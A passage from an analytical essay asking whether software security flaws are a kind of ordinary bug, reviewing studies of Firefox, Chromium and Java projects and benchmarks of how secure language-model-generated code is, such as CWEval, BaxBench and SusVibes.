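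However, the two models' equal performance shows less than it seems to, because both used the same measurements, which researchers had originally chosen for finding faults. A dedicated model can't learn what sets vulnerabilities apart if nothing in its data distinguishes them from other faults. Shin and Williams cite earlier work by Neuhaus and colleagues, who predicted vulnerable components in Mozilla's code from the files each component imports and the functions it calls, with 70% precision and 45% recall. These figures are not directly comparable with those of the two models because they are for whole components, not single files, but what a piece of code does may be a better guide to its security than how many faults it has had.

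### Chromium

Camilo and colleagues had much more data, with 374,686 entries from Chromium's bug tracker and 703 vulnerabilities. They picked five releases, about a year apart, from 2010 to 2014. For every file in a release, they counted the bugs from the year before and the vulnerabilities from the year after, to test whether bugs predict later vulnerabilities.

In all five releases, vulnerable files had more prior bugs than other files, but the difference was modest. Camilo and colleagues measured how much the distributions of bug counts in the two groups overlapped, and found overlaps of 71% to 89%. Identical distributions would overlap by 100%, so a higher overlap means a weaker link. In release 5.0, where the link was strongest, the average vulnerable file had more bugs than about 77% of the other files. In release 19.0, where it was weakest, the figure was about 61%, and 50% would mean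 no link at all.

They also imagined a rushed security audit with time for only 20 files, and ranked all files of at least 25 lines by bug density (bugs per line). The top 20 contained at most 1.4% of the vulnerabilities, while an ideal choice of 20 files would have contained 12% on average. When they also ranked the files by vulnerability density, the two top-20 lists shared no files in any of the five releases.

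That last result is weak evidence. Dividing by length favours short files, so a 25-line file with one vulnerability ranks above a 1,000-line file with 30. Both lists may therefore consist largely of small files with one or two reports each. Two lists of 20 drawn at random from the 2,276 files in the smallest release would share only 0.18 files on average, so we would also expect no overlap if bugs and vulnerabilities were unrelated. The result rules out little more than a very tight link. The link reappears further down the ranking. In release 11.0, the 30% of files with the highest bug density contained 60% of the later vulnerabilities, twice as many as a random 30% would.

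Bugs don't seem to predict even the most severe vulnerabilities. In a longer analysis of the same Chromium data, the number of bugs in a file was not strongly correlated with these vulnerabilities, whether severity was judged by a severity score or by the size of the reward for reporting them.

### The files that nobody had repaired

Part of the disagreement may arise because Camilo and colleagues excluded from their analysis every file that developers had never repaired for a bug or a vulnerability. They had no data on the quality of those files, which made up between 69% and 77% of the files in each release.

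Applying the same rule to Firefox removes the 8,721 files with neither kind of defect, or 79% of the total. The share of vulnerable files then changes as follows:

| | All files | Without the 8,721 |
|---|---|---|
| **Faulty** | 294 of 2,261 (13%) | 294 of 2,261 (13%) |
| **Not faulty** | 69 of 8,790 (0.8%) | 69 of 69 (100%) |

Faulty files were far more likely than others to be vulnerable. Now they are far less likely, although Firefox hasn't changed, because the only files without faults left in the data are vulnerable ones. The same thing happens at a college that admits people for either good grades or athletic talent. Every student there with poor grades is a good athlete, so students with good grades are less likely to be good athletes, even if grades and athletic talent are unrelated in the population.

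The effect must be milder in the Chromium study, because Camilo and colleagues compared numbers of bugs and not just their presence or absence. Other Firefox figures, from Shin and Williams, give an idea of its size. The median number of faults in the previous release was 8 for vulnerable files, 4 for faulty files and 0 for files with neither defect. The comparison is therefore mostly between 8 and 0 when all files are included, but closer to 8 against 4 when the files with neither defect are left out.

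That is close to what Camilo and colleagues found. Their published medians appear to be natural logarithms of bug counts. Converted back, the medians are about 7 earlier bugs for vulnerable files and 4 for other files in release 5.0, and about 5 and 4 in release 19.0. (If the researchers added one to each count before taking the logarithm, as is common, each number is one lower.) The match is only rough, because the two projects recorded bugs differently and over different periods. Still, the two browsers may be more alike than the studies' conclusions suggest.

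Including files with no reported defects can bias the comparison, and so can excluding them. Such a file may be well written, or it may have no reports because hardly anyone runs it, so the lack of reports is weak evidence of quality. But excluding all such files also removes the good code needed for comparison with the bad.

### Other differences between the two studies

The link in Firefox may also look stronger than it is. Shin and Williams took the ordinary faults from the same bug database that Mozilla's security advisories refer to, and they don't describe removing the security reports before counting faults. If those reports stayed in, a single report could make a file count as both faulty and vulnerable, which would account for some of the 294 files with both defects. The figures for the previous release don't have this problem, because those faults came from earlier reports.

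For Chromium, the true correlation between bugs and vulnerabilities could instead be stronger than the published one, if many of the supposed bugs were really new features. Chromium's tracker holds planned features and other tasks as well as bugs, and Camilo and colleagues counted a "bug" whenever a change to a file was linked to an entry. Shin and Williams, by contrast, used a text classifier with a precision of 85% to separate faults from requests for improvements.

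Both studies count only vulnerabilities that somebody has found. Li and Paxson, in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, estimate that more than a third of security issues had been in the code for over three years before developers fixed them. Some files that the Firefox models seemed to flag wrongly may therefore have contained unreported vulnerabilities. The link could also look stronger than it is, because people who search for vulnerabilities may concentrate on code with a bad reputation and so find more there.

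### Longer files have more of everything

File length could also explain a link between bugs and vulnerabilities, because vulnerable files were much longer than other files in both browsers. In Firefox, the average vulnerable file had 867 lines, compared with 480 for the average faulty file and 136 for files with neither defect. Vulnerable files were 3% of Firefox's files but contained about 14% of its code. In Chromium, judging by the converted medians, vulnerable files were two to three times as long as the others.

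File length alone can produce a correlation between bugs and vulnerabilities across files. Suppose a project has 900 files of 50 lines and 100 files of 1,000 lines. Each line has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing an ordinary bug and, independently, a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a vulnerability. The probability that a file with *L* lines has at least one bug is then 1 − 0.999ᴸ, and the probability that it has at least one vulnerability is 1 − 0.9999ᴸ.

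| | Files | Chance of a bug | Chance of a vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Short files** | 900 | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| **Long files** | 100 | 63% | 9.5% |

In this project, about 5.8% of the faulty files are vulnerable, compared with 0.9% of the others. The difference is nearly sevenfold even though no mistake in the example causes both kinds of defect. The ratio in Firefox was about seventeen, so file length could account for a good part of it. File length also makes the fault model's success less impressive. The third of Firefox's files that the model flagged contained 67% of all lines, so an inspector who checked every flagged file would have to read two thirds of the browser's code.

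Camilo and colleagues tested the role of length directly. They first predicted vulnerabilities from file length alone, then added the number of earlier bugs, and looked at how much better the model fitted. The table shows the share of the variation between files that each model explained, on a scale from 0 to 1. (The technical name is *deviance explained*.)

| Release | Length alone | Length and all earlier bugs | Length and earlier security bugs |
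|---|---|---|---|
| **5.0** | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| **11.0** | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| **19.0** | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| **27.0** | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| **35.0** | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

After release 5.0, a file's bug count added almost nothing to its length as a predictor of vulnerabilities. This is the most direct evidence from either browser against the just-bugs view. The case-by-case view also gets little support, since a model that added crashes, compatibility problems and regressions (features that used to work and no longer do) was only slightly better than length alone. On that view, crashes should be a warning sign, because the memory errors behind many crashes are also the ones attackers exploit.

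This analysis has three limitations. It still leaves out files that nobody had repaired. A file's length can also be measured exactly, while the number of *reported* bugs is a noisy measure of how buggy the file is, so a regression will tend to attribute to length some of what is due to bugs. Finally, length may contribute to both bugs and vulnerabilities. If programmers make more mistakes of both kinds in long, tangled files because they lose track of the code, adjusting for length removes part of the connection the model was meant to detect.

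The right-hand column shows that in the last two releases, adding earlier *security* bugs to length explained two or three times as much as length alone. These files may be prone to security flaws in particular because they handle data from strangers, as code that decodes images from websites does. Or researchers who have found a vulnerability in a file may return to look for more.

### Careless projects and dangerous input

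The results change again when researchers compare whole projects and separate the types of flaw. In *Dismal Code*, Mitropoulos, Karakoidas and colleagues (2013) ran the static analyser FindBugs on 115,214 releases of 17,505 Java projects. FindBugs sorts its warnings into categories such as incorrect code, slow code and bad style. Most of these categories were correlated, so a project with many warnings in one tended to have many in the others.

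Mitropoulos and colleagues found, however, that severe flaws in input handling had at most a weak correlation with any other category, and suggested that they might take "a special kind of blunder". These flaws included path traversal (the weakness in the archive function) and *SQL injection*, in which an attacker's text becomes part of a database command. Their correlation with program size was also low, at 0.19, compared with 0.36 to 0.68 for the other categories. Milder security warnings, most of them about breaches of good program design, behaved like the other categories and had a correlation with program size of 0.65.

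This is what the case-by-case view predicts. Breaches of good design are a matter of general tidiness, while preventing injection requires thinking about what an attacker might type. But rarity explains part of the difference here too. Fewer than 5% of the releases had any severe input flaw. Mitropoulos and colleagues used a *rank correlation*, which compares the order of the releases by size with their order by number of flaws, and more than 95% of the releases were tied at zero. If *q* is the share of releases with at least one flaw, the highest rank correlation possible is

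$$\sqrt{1-(1-q)^3}.$$

For *q* = 0.048 the maximum is about 0.37, reached only if the very largest releases, and no others, had such flaws. The observed 0.19 is about half of that. The link between size and severe input flaws is therefore weaker than for most other categories, but not nearly as weak as comparing 0.19 with 0.65 suggests.

A simpler explanation, which Mitropoulos and colleagues also offer, is that code that takes no input from users can't have these flaws, however long or sloppy it is. A big arithmetic library may be full of bugs but have no injection flaw because it never queries a database. All their data are warnings from a static analyser, so some of the reported flaws are false alarms and some real flaws are missing. Java also checks the bounds of every array while a program runs, so the study leaves out the memory errors that should most resemble ordinary bugs.

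By contrast, Gegick and colleagues, in a study of a Cisco system summarised by Shin and Williams, ranked the system's components using ordinary failures and found 57% of the vulnerable components in the top 9% of the ranking, although nearly half of the components they flagged were false positives. Ordinary failures can therefore be a useful warning in some commercial systems. It is hard to tell from one system whether this is because of the kind of software, the kind of flaw or the size of the components.

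### The same place but not the same cause

Even perfect data on where bugs and vulnerabilities occur would not settle whether security flaws are just ordinary bugs. If every security flaw came from an ordinary slip, the slips could be spread over the whole project, but only those that an attacker can reach would be vulnerabilities, so vulnerabilities would cluster in the exposed files. The correlation between the two could then be weak even though the just-bugs view was true. A correlation could also appear if that view were false, because a long file may contain both a loop that stops too early and a breakable cipher that have nothing else in common.

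*A comprehensive study on security bug characteristics* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2021) analysed reports on 1,076 vulnerabilities in Firefox, the Linux kernel and three other projects. It attributed about 42% to memory errors, 34% to configuration errors and 11% to missing or faulty input checks. The large share of memory errors doesn't show that vulnerabilities are just ordinary bugs, because 88% of the sample came from Firefox and the kernel, both written mostly in languages that let programmers make such errors. There is also no matching breakdown of ordinary bugs in the same projects, so we can't tell whether their mix of causes differs.

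Causes are also hard to classify. When two of the researchers first sorted a small part of the reports independently, their agreement was only about 25%, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100% is perfect. It rose above 90% only after training and several rounds of discussion. In one flaw, the kernel converted a large integer to a smaller type, which made a bounds check fail. Wei and colleagues put this under "security configuration", but another reader might well have called it an ordinary arithmetic error.

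In *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities*, Iannone, Guadagni and colleagues took a different approach and studied what programmers were doing when they introduced vulnerabilities. They traced 3,663 vulnerabilities in 1,096 open-source projects to their origins by finding which earlier changes had last touched the repaired lines. If a repair only added lines, such as a missing check, they looked at the lines next to it. They inspected a sample of 376 results by hand and found that 68% were correct, so the method is informative but far from exact.

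They found that 37% of the changes that contributed to a vulnerability were meant to fix a bug, and about 70% involved maintenance of some kind. The 37% would be evidence that fixing bugs tends to cause vulnerabilities, and so that the two have a common source, only if bug fixes were a smaller share of all changes. Li and Paxson provide a rough estimate of that share. To train a classifier, they labelled 400 randomly chosen changes from several hundred projects by hand, and 136 of them (34%) were bug fixes. The projects and labelling methods differ, but the similar percentages suggest that a bug fix is about as likely to contribute to a vulnerability as any other change.

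Out-of-bounds writes, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory, may be an exception, because 53% of the changes that led to them were bug fixes. These flaws are among the most like ordinary bugs, so the result fits the case-by-case view. But it is based on only about 100 vulnerabilities, mainly in C and C++ projects, which may have more bug fixes to begin with.

Iannone and colleagues traced the average vulnerability to 4.7 contributing changes, but the average case of SQL injection to 18.4. In ExponentCMS, a program for managing websites, they traced a single reported vulnerability to over 200 changes, in which developers had added one unprotected database query after another. That count is somewhat inflated, because the repair also fixed other kinds of flaw and touched many files at once. Still, programmers who make a slip usually get the same thing right elsewhere, so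 those who repeat a mistake in file after file probably don't know that it is a mistake. Iannone and colleagues suspect this of ExponentCMS's contributors. This suggests that many injection flaws come from missing knowledge rather than lapses of attention.

Experience with a project doesn't seem to protect much against introducing vulnerabilities. Newcomers made 43% of the changes that contributed to them, and experts made 40%. The experts could still have been more careful, since they may write far more code or take on the riskier parts of it. Iannone and colleagues also measured experience by how long someone had worked on the project, which may not reflect how much they know about attacks.

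### What the repairs look like

If vulnerabilities were a random sample of ordinary bugs, their fixes should look like other bug fixes. Li and Paxson compared about 4,000 security fixes with more than 6,000 other bug fixes from the same 682 open-source projects.

| | Security fixes | Other bug fixes |
|---|---|---|
| **Median number of lines changed** | 7 | 16 |
| **Change more than 100 lines** | 6% | 20% |
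| **Change only one file** | 70% | 55% |
| **Change only one function** | 59% | 42% |
| **Make the program shorter** | 9% | 18% |

Security fixes are smaller and more localized than fixes for other bugs, and they tend to add a condition. The two-line check missing from the archive function is typical. A comparison of 583 vulnerabilities with 583 other defects from Firefox, Chrome and phpMyAdmin (a database management tool) found that developers were more likely to fix the vulnerabilities by changing conditional logic, the code that decides what to do in each case. Iannone and colleagues likewise found that most vulnerability fixes add code that checks input.

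This fits the idea that a vulnerability is usually something a program should have refused to do. It's less clear whether it is evidence about causes. Developers have good reason to keep a security fix small, because they want to release it quickly without breaking anything, and they may tidy up the surrounding code later. With an ordinary bug, they can take longer and include the tidying in the fix. Heartbleed also needed only a short check, and it arose because the code didn't follow the published standard.

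Fixing a known vulnerability seems no more error-prone than fixing any other bug. Li and Paxson estimate that 7% of security fixes were incomplete and 5% caused new problems. Both figures are probably too low, but they are roughly comparable to earlier estimates of 9% to 25% for bug fixes in general. Rajbhandari, Zibran and Eishita found in *Security Versus Performance Bugs* that Chromium developers reopened 1.09% of fixed security bugs and 1.13% of bugs that concerned neither security nor speed. The developers who fixed security bugs had more experience, averaging 16 earlier fixes against 6. This may be why the results were equally good, or the project's managers may just give urgent work to people they know.

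Noticing a vulnerability appears to be harder than fixing it. In the comparison of 583 pairs, vulnerabilities were found later in development than other defects. Half of the vulnerabilities that Iannone and colleagues traced stayed in the code for at least 511 days. One was in CivetWeb, a small web server whose main source file had grown to more than 19,000 lines. Developers changed that file 1,692 times before they fixed the flaw by correcting two comparisons.

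## Whether models that write better code also write safer code

Language models allow a more direct test than studies of human-written code, which can only examine where past mistakes occurred. Companies release new versions every few months, and researchers can give each version the same tasks. If avoiding security flaws is part of ordinary programming skill, a model that gets better at writing working code should also get better at making it safe.

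### Thirty-two models on the same tasks

In a study from October 2026, Santos de Moura and colleagues tested 32 models on the 119 tasks of CWEval. The models came from seven families, two of them proprietary (Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT) and five with weights that anyone can download (Qwen, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Z.ai's GLM and Moonshot's Kimi). The study included three successive flagship releases from each family, along with smaller and cheaper versions where these existed. Each model wrote 100 programs per task from prompts that did not mention security, which produced 380,800 programs across all models.

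In every family, the newest flagship wrote more code that was both working and secure than the first one did. But with one attempt per task, the newest flagships still had functionality-security gaps ranging from 13 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows how much each family's gap changed from its first flagship to its newest.

| Family | Change with one attempt (points) | Change with 50 attempts (points) |
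|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | −17.5 | −14.8 |
| **DeepSeek** | −9.4 | −16.0 |
| **MiniMax** | −5.6 | −8.5 |
| **Qwen** | −5.0 | −3.3 (not significant) |
| **Z.ai** | −4.6 | −7.7 |
| **Moonshot** | −3.7 | No significant change |
| **Google** | −2.7 (not significant) | −10.7 |

The families are hard to compare because the period covered by each one's three releases ranges from 5 to 27 months. OpenAI's run from GPT-4o in May 2024 to July 2026, while MiniMax's all fall within half a year. OpenAI and Google also moved from models that answer immediately to models that reason first. That change can't fully explain the progress, since DeepSeek's gap shrank even though none of its tested models reasoned before answering.

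Progress was also uneven. OpenAI's gap was slightly wider in the newer GPT-5.6 Sol than in GPT-5. With 50 attempts, the gaps of Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot all widened at the middle release before narrowing. That gap is roughly the share of tasks for which a model produces a working solution but never a secure one, so these middle releases seem to have lost the ability to solve some tasks securely.

Qwen 3 Coder, the middle release of the three Qwen flagships, was specialised for programming. It was clearly the least secure of the three on six of the 16 weaknesses that caused the most trouble. It was also the only one that did not reason before answering, so we can't tell whether the specialisation or the lack of reasoning made the difference.

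### Smarter but not safer?

*Smarter, but Not Safer*, an earlier study by Cannavale and colleagues on the same tasks, reached a gloomier conclusion. It followed four releases each of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama. Each model wrote ten programs per task, and a task counted as solved if at least one succeeded. For the last release in each family, the gap was 10 points for GPT, 17.7 for Claude and 25.2 for Llama.

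The title of Cannavale and colleagues' paper fits only the Llama models, whose gap did not change significantly. They describe the narrowing for the other two families as marginal, at about 5 points, which is roughly the change between the first release and the second. But they estimate with their own statistical model that by the last release the gap had narrowed by 12.9 points for Claude and 21.6 for GPT. The share of tasks with a working solution had levelled off at 90% to 95%, so on this benchmark the GPT and Claude models became considerably safer but barely better at writing working code.

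The benchmark's design partly explains why functional scores hardly rose. Peng and colleagues wrote specifications so clear that an ordinary model would usually pass the functional tests, so that they could notice if security training later made a model's code work less often. But once a model solves nearly all of the tasks, its functional score can't show how much better it has become at harder programming. So a rise in security scores while functional scores stayed flat isn't good evidence that writing secure code and writing working code are separate skills.

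Llama's lack of progress does not seem typical of models with downloadable weights, since all five such families in the later study narrowed their gap. Llama 4 Scout, the last Llama release in the earlier study, was also a smaller model in its generation. Cannavale and colleagues chose it partly because they lacked the computing power for the largest one.

Results from static analysers look worse. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) covered more than 150 models and found that only 55% of tasks ended in secure code, while over 95% of the code had correct syntax. But correct syntax is much easier to achieve than passing a functional test, and Veracode, which sells security tools, judged security by scanning the code instead of attacking it.

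### Why the gap can mislead

Google's models appear to have made the least progress in the table above, mostly because the gap is measured as a share of all programs, not just working ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the first release, had a func@1 of 69% and a func-sec@1 of about 38%. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached about 94% and 66%, so the gap barely moved, from 31 points to 28. But the conditional vulnerability rate, the share of *working* programs that are insecure, fell from about 45% to about 30%.

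With one attempt per task, the gap is func@1 multiplied by the conditional rate (CVR). If a model writes more working programs at the same CVR, both the gap and func-sec@1 rise. The right-hand column below shows what would have happened if Google's models had improved at writing working code but learned nothing about security.

| | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro with the old CVR |
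|---|---|---|---|
| **func@1** | 69% | 94% | 94% |
| **func-sec@1** | 38% | 66% | 52% |
| **Gap** | 31 points | 28 points | 42 points |
| **CVR** | 45% | 30% | 45% |

If security had not improved, func-sec@1 would still have risen by 14 points, about half of the actual rise, and the gap would have grown to 42 points. The gap stayed at about 30 points, so working programs did become safer.

The CVR must also have fallen in all seven families, because it equals the gap divided by the sum of the gap and func-sec@1, and in each family the estimated gap shrank while func-sec@1 rose. OpenAI's CVR fell by more than half, since the gap went from 30 points to 13 while func@1 increased. The just-bugs view predicts this decline. It counts against the strict form of the separate-kind view, which holds that working programs stay about as insecure as before.

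Ren (2026), in *False Security Confidence in Benign LLM Code Generation*, also argues for the conditional rate, because people are most likely to trust programs that work. But Ren recommends always reporting the functional score next to it.

The choice of measure also changes some published conclusions about small models. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that GLM 4.7 Flash had almost the same gap as the much larger GLM 4.7, because its func@1 and func-sec@1 were both lower by a similar amount. They concluded that the small model was weaker overall but not specifically less secure. However, if the gap is the same and fewer programs work, a larger share of the working programs must be insecure.

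The conditional rate can also mislead, because different models solve different tasks. A benchmark might have an easy task, where 10% of working programs are insecure, and a hard task, where 90% are. An old model that always solves the easy task but solves the hard one only a tenth of the time has a CVR of 17%. A new model that always solves both has a CVR of 50%, even though its code for each task is just as safe as the old model's. To rule out this effect, we have to compare models on one kind of task at a time.

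### Equal at programming, unequal at security

Several pairs of models are about equally good at writing working code but differ in how secure their code is, which would be unexpected if security were simply part of programming skill. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a small model, wrote working code nearly as often as DeepSeek V4 Pro, but its gap was 5.9 points wider. Santos de Moura and colleagues found no significant difference in 13 of their 22 comparisons of a small model with its flagship. In eight of the other nine, the small model had the wider gap.

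CWEval's easy tasks may hide some differences in programming skill, so a harder benchmark is a better place to look for such pairs. On *DualGauge*, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were nearly tied, each producing working code for a little under half of the tasks within five attempts. When the code also had to be secure, their scores were far apart, with GPT-5's falling from 44.6% to 23.7%.

The same benchmark tested two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a base version trained only to continue text and a version further trained to follow instructions. The base version passed all functional tests on 19.8% of Python tasks at the first attempt, and the later version passed on 19.5%. But the share of programs that passed all the security tests rose from 12.5% to 18.6%. Much of that rise was in programs that didn't work, since the share that passed both sets of tests rose only from 4.0% to 5.1%. Security can therefore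 improve without function, but this one example provides little evidence about whether working code became safer.

These comparisons count against a strong version of the just-bugs view, in which a single measure of programming skill would predict both how well a model's code works and how secure it is. They are compatible with a weaker version, in which the two skills overlap but each model has learned a somewhat different mix of them.

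### Some weaknesses fade and others return

The averages combine weaknesses that behave very differently. Santos de Moura and colleagues computed the conditional vulnerability rate separately for each weakness, and the 16 weaknesses with the highest rates show at least four patterns.

| Weakness | Change in newer models | View it favours |
|---|---|---|
| **Server-side request forgery** | Less common in every family | Just bugs |
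| **Log injection and HTTP response splitting** | Still in nearly all working programs | Separate kind |
| **Path traversal and cross-site scripting** | Much less common in some families, not in others | Separate kind or case by case |
| **Uncontrolled resource use, out-of-bounds reads and integer overflow** | More common in some of the newest models | Separate kind |

The clearest improvement is in *server-side request forgery*, where an attacker gets a server to fetch an address that the attacker can't reach directly, such as an administration page on a company's internal network. In every family, the rate of this flaw was lower in the newest release than in the first, for both large and small models.

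By contrast, almost every working program in the log injection tasks let an attacker forge log entries, whatever the model's age or maker. *HTTP response splitting* is a closely related mistake. A web server sends a browser several lines of instructions, called headers, before it sends the page. If a visitor's text goes into a header with its line breaks intact, the visitor can add more headers or even replace the page. GPT-5 avoided this in more than half of its working programs, but GPT-5.6 Sol lost part of that gain, and no other family made much progress. Removing the line breaks prevents either flaw. Models that can solve much harder problems can certainly do that, so they are unlikely to need more programming ability.

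*Cross-site scripting* lets an attacker insert their own code into a web page that other people will open. OpenAI's flagship stopped writing code with this flaw. The flagships of Google, DeepSeek and MiniMax improved a great deal, while Qwen's flaw rate stayed at the maximum and Moonshot's got worse. On path traversal, OpenAI and DeepSeek made strong progress, but all the other newest models still left at least half of their working programs open to it. All these families had become good at writing working code, so general skill doesn't explain why only some learned to avoid these flaws.

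The weaknesses that got worse are the hardest to reconcile with the just-bugs view. One is *uncontrolled resource use*, in which an attacker's input keeps a program busy for so long that nobody else can use it. The task involves searching a text for a pattern that the user supplies. Earlier models wrote a plain text search. The newest flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek treat the pattern as a *regular expression*, a small language for describing text, in which `a+` means "one or more a's". This makes the function more powerful, but it also lets an attacker supply the pattern `(a+)+$` and a text of 30 a's followed by an exclamation mark. There are 2²⁹, or more than 500 million, ways to divide 30 a's into groups, and many regular-expression programs try them all before reporting that there is no match. The more sophisticated solution still passes the functional test, but it is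 less secure than the plain text search.

Out-of-bounds reads also became more common in the newest OpenAI models, up from zero in GPT-4o. Cannavale and colleagues found the same rise in GPT and Claude. On the relevant tasks, none of the working programs by GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3.5 Sonnet had this flaw, while all of those by GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of *integer overflow* of any newest model, though its predecessor had almost none. In an integer overflow, a calculation produces a number too large for the space reserved for it, so the program continues with a wrong value.

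These last results are also a problem for the case-by-case view. Under that view, out-of-bounds reads should have faded first because they are so much like ordinary bugs, and flaws that require imagining an attacker should have lasted longer. Log injection fits this prediction. But request forgery also requires imagining an attacker, and it faded while out-of-bounds reads came back. The view seems right that weaknesses differ, but wrong about which ones ordinary skill removes.

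The view that security flaws are a kind of ordinary bug does better at explaining how common the flaws are overall. Santos de Moura and colleagues grouped the tasks about memory safety in C separately, and in every model that group had the lowest rate of insecure working programs. Part of the reason may be that a program with a memory error often crashes or returns the wrong answer, as one would expect if these flaws resemble ordinary bugs. The program then fails the functional test and doesn't count as working.

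This evidence about individual weaknesses isn't very strong. CWEval tests several of them with only one or two tasks, and a model often writes much the same solution every time, so a single change in that solution can move the rate for a weakness from 0% to 100%. The two studies also used the same tasks, so their agreement about log injection and out-of-bounds reads doesn't show that the pattern would hold on other tasks. CWEval has been public since January 2025, and newer models' training data may include its tasks and solutions. That could explain some of the improvement, but not the flaws that persisted or came back.

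### Larger programs and newer models

CWEval's tasks are single functions, but people now ask models for whole features or applications. *BaxBench* (2025) has 392 tasks, each requiring the complete *backend* of an application, the part that runs on a server and handles data and requests. Its security tests attack the finished program in ways a visitor could. In the original results, the attacks succeeded against about half of the programs that worked. The true share of vulnerable programs may be higher, because a program that withstands these attacks may still be open to others.

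*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) repeated both benchmarks in October 2026 with thirteen models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. The table shows the share of programs that both worked and were secure on the first attempt.

| Models | CWEval | BaxBench |
|---|---|---|
| **Three leading closed models** | 73–75% | 56–59% |
| **Leading models with downloadable weights** | 57–69% | 40–52% |
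| **Three weaker models with downloadable weights** | 45–49% | 26–33% |

Models that did better in recent programming contests also tended to do better on both benchmarks. Across the thirteen models, contest scores had a correlation of 0.95 with CWEval scores and 0.97 with BaxBench scores, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Kadam concludes that stronger models write safer code by default.

But these correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because both security scores count only programs that work. If half of every model's working programs were insecure, func-sec@1 would be half of func@1, and the correlation between the two would be 1. We would therefore expect a correlation as high as 0.97 even if better models' working code were no safer.

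Another of Kadam's results avoids this problem because it comes from static analysers, which don't check whether code works. They found fewer security issues per thousand lines in the code of stronger models, with a correlation of −0.97. Static analysers miss a great deal, but this suggests that the two abilities rise together. Not every good quality improves this way, since contest scores had almost no correlation (0.22) with how efficient the code was. Still, the companies with the best programming models may also put the most effort into security, so even a real correlation between the two abilities wouldn't show that they are one skill.

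The gap is much wider when a model has to work within an existing project. Kadam also used SusVibes, a set of 186 tasks in which a coding agent (a model that can edit files and run programs by itself) adds code to a real Python project. For all the leading models, the pass rate was 38 to 44 percentage points higher on the functional tests than on the security tests, so at least 38% of each model's working solutions were insecure.

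*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) examines the effect of task size. It starts from 150 vulnerabilities in real projects and makes three tasks from each by removing the vulnerable code along with increasing amounts of other code. For example, a service that attaches disks to a computer had a flaw that let attackers run their own commands. In the smallest task, the agent writes only the method that builds and runs the disk command. In the next, it writes the whole file, and in the largest it rebuilds the entire package. On average, the agent has to replace 155 lines in the smallest tasks, 1,782 in the middle ones and 4,120 in the largest. The instructions describe what the code should do and never mention security.

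The six agents passed the functional tests on 74% to 91% of the 450 tasks. Claude Fable 5 had the highest rate of code that was both working and secure, at 25.1%, and the others ranged from 16.4% to 24.7%. These figures imply that at least 65% of each agent's working solutions were insecure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the gap between the two rates was at least 48 points, compared with 13 points on CWEval.

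These rates are a poor guide to how often agents write insecure code in everyday work. Human programmers had already made a dangerous mistake in each of these places, and Wu and colleagues favoured cases with long repairs and large projects. An agent's code also had to pass every security test for a task, about seven on average. But the results show that a small gap on short, well-known tasks doesn't stay small on harder ones.

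Comparing tasks of different sizes gives better evidence on whether writing working code and writing secure code are one skill or two. When the agents had more code to write, they completed fewer tasks, but their code was no less secure. If security flaws were ordinary mistakes, tasks that lead to more mistakes of other kinds should also lead to more security flaws. Agents that took more steps didn't write safer code either, although extra steps give an agent more chances to test its program and fix ordinary mistakes.

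Agents were also inconsistent. An agent that avoided a vulnerability at one size often introduced it at another, and even the best agent solved only 12% of the 150 cases securely at all three sizes. Agents almost never avoided flaws that depend on an unwritten policy, such as who is allowed to see which records. An agent can't infer such a rule from a description of what the code should do, or learn of it from functional tests.

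## Why models write code that works but can be attacked

Models still introduce some flaws they could easily avoid, such as log injection, so a lack of programming ability can't be the only cause. Researchers have suggested several other causes, most of which could also produce ordinary bugs. Each shared cause supports the view that security flaws are just a special case of ordinary bugs.

| Cause | Ordinary bug | Security flaw | Shared? |
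|---|---|---|---|
| **Unstated requirements** | The prompt doesn't mention that a date can be empty | The prompt doesn't mention that an archive may come from a stranger | Yes, but prompts leave out security more often |
| **Unused knowledge** | The model knows the leap-year rule but doesn't apply it | The model knows about `../` but doesn't check for it | Yes |
| **Training data** | The model copies a common mistake | The model copies a common insecure habit | Probably |
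| **Rewards for passing tests** | Broken code earns less, so training discourages the bug | Working code earns the full reward, with or without the flaw | Only for flaws that make tests fail |
| **Languages and libraries** | A function is easy to misuse | A function has an unsafe default | Yes |
| **Sensitivity to wording** | A typo in the prompt leads to a broken program | A typo in the prompt leads to a missing check | Yes |

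### Requirements that nobody stated

CWEval's prompts deliberately leave out security, so some of the gap between func@k and func-sec@k may come from the prompts rather than the models. Similarly, if a prompt didn't say what a function should return, few programs would pass the functional test, but we wouldn't blame the model.

One way to check is to ask for secure code. Peng and colleagues added "Your code should be secure and should NOT contain any vulnerability" to the prompts and tested four models from 2024. The table shows results for a single attempt without and with the reminder. The last column, the share of working programs that are insecure, follows from the other two.

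| Model | func@1 | func-sec@1 | CVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o mini** | 75.4% → 75.2% | 44.5% → 48.2% | 41% → 36% |
| **Claude 3.5 Haiku** | 73.8% → 71.6% | 43.2% → 47.1% | 41% → 34% |
| **Gemini 1.5 Flash** | 70.7% → 68.2% | 35.3% → 36.2% | 50% → 47% |
| **Llama 3.1 70B** | 71.8% → 65.8% | 39.6% → 36.9% | 45% → 44% |

Claude 3.5 Haiku gained more with ten attempts per task. Its func-sec@10 rose from 56.5% to 66.3%, while its func@10 fell from 85.3% to 84.3%. The reminder mostly made Llama's results worse, because the model wrote working code less often and that code was hardly any safer.

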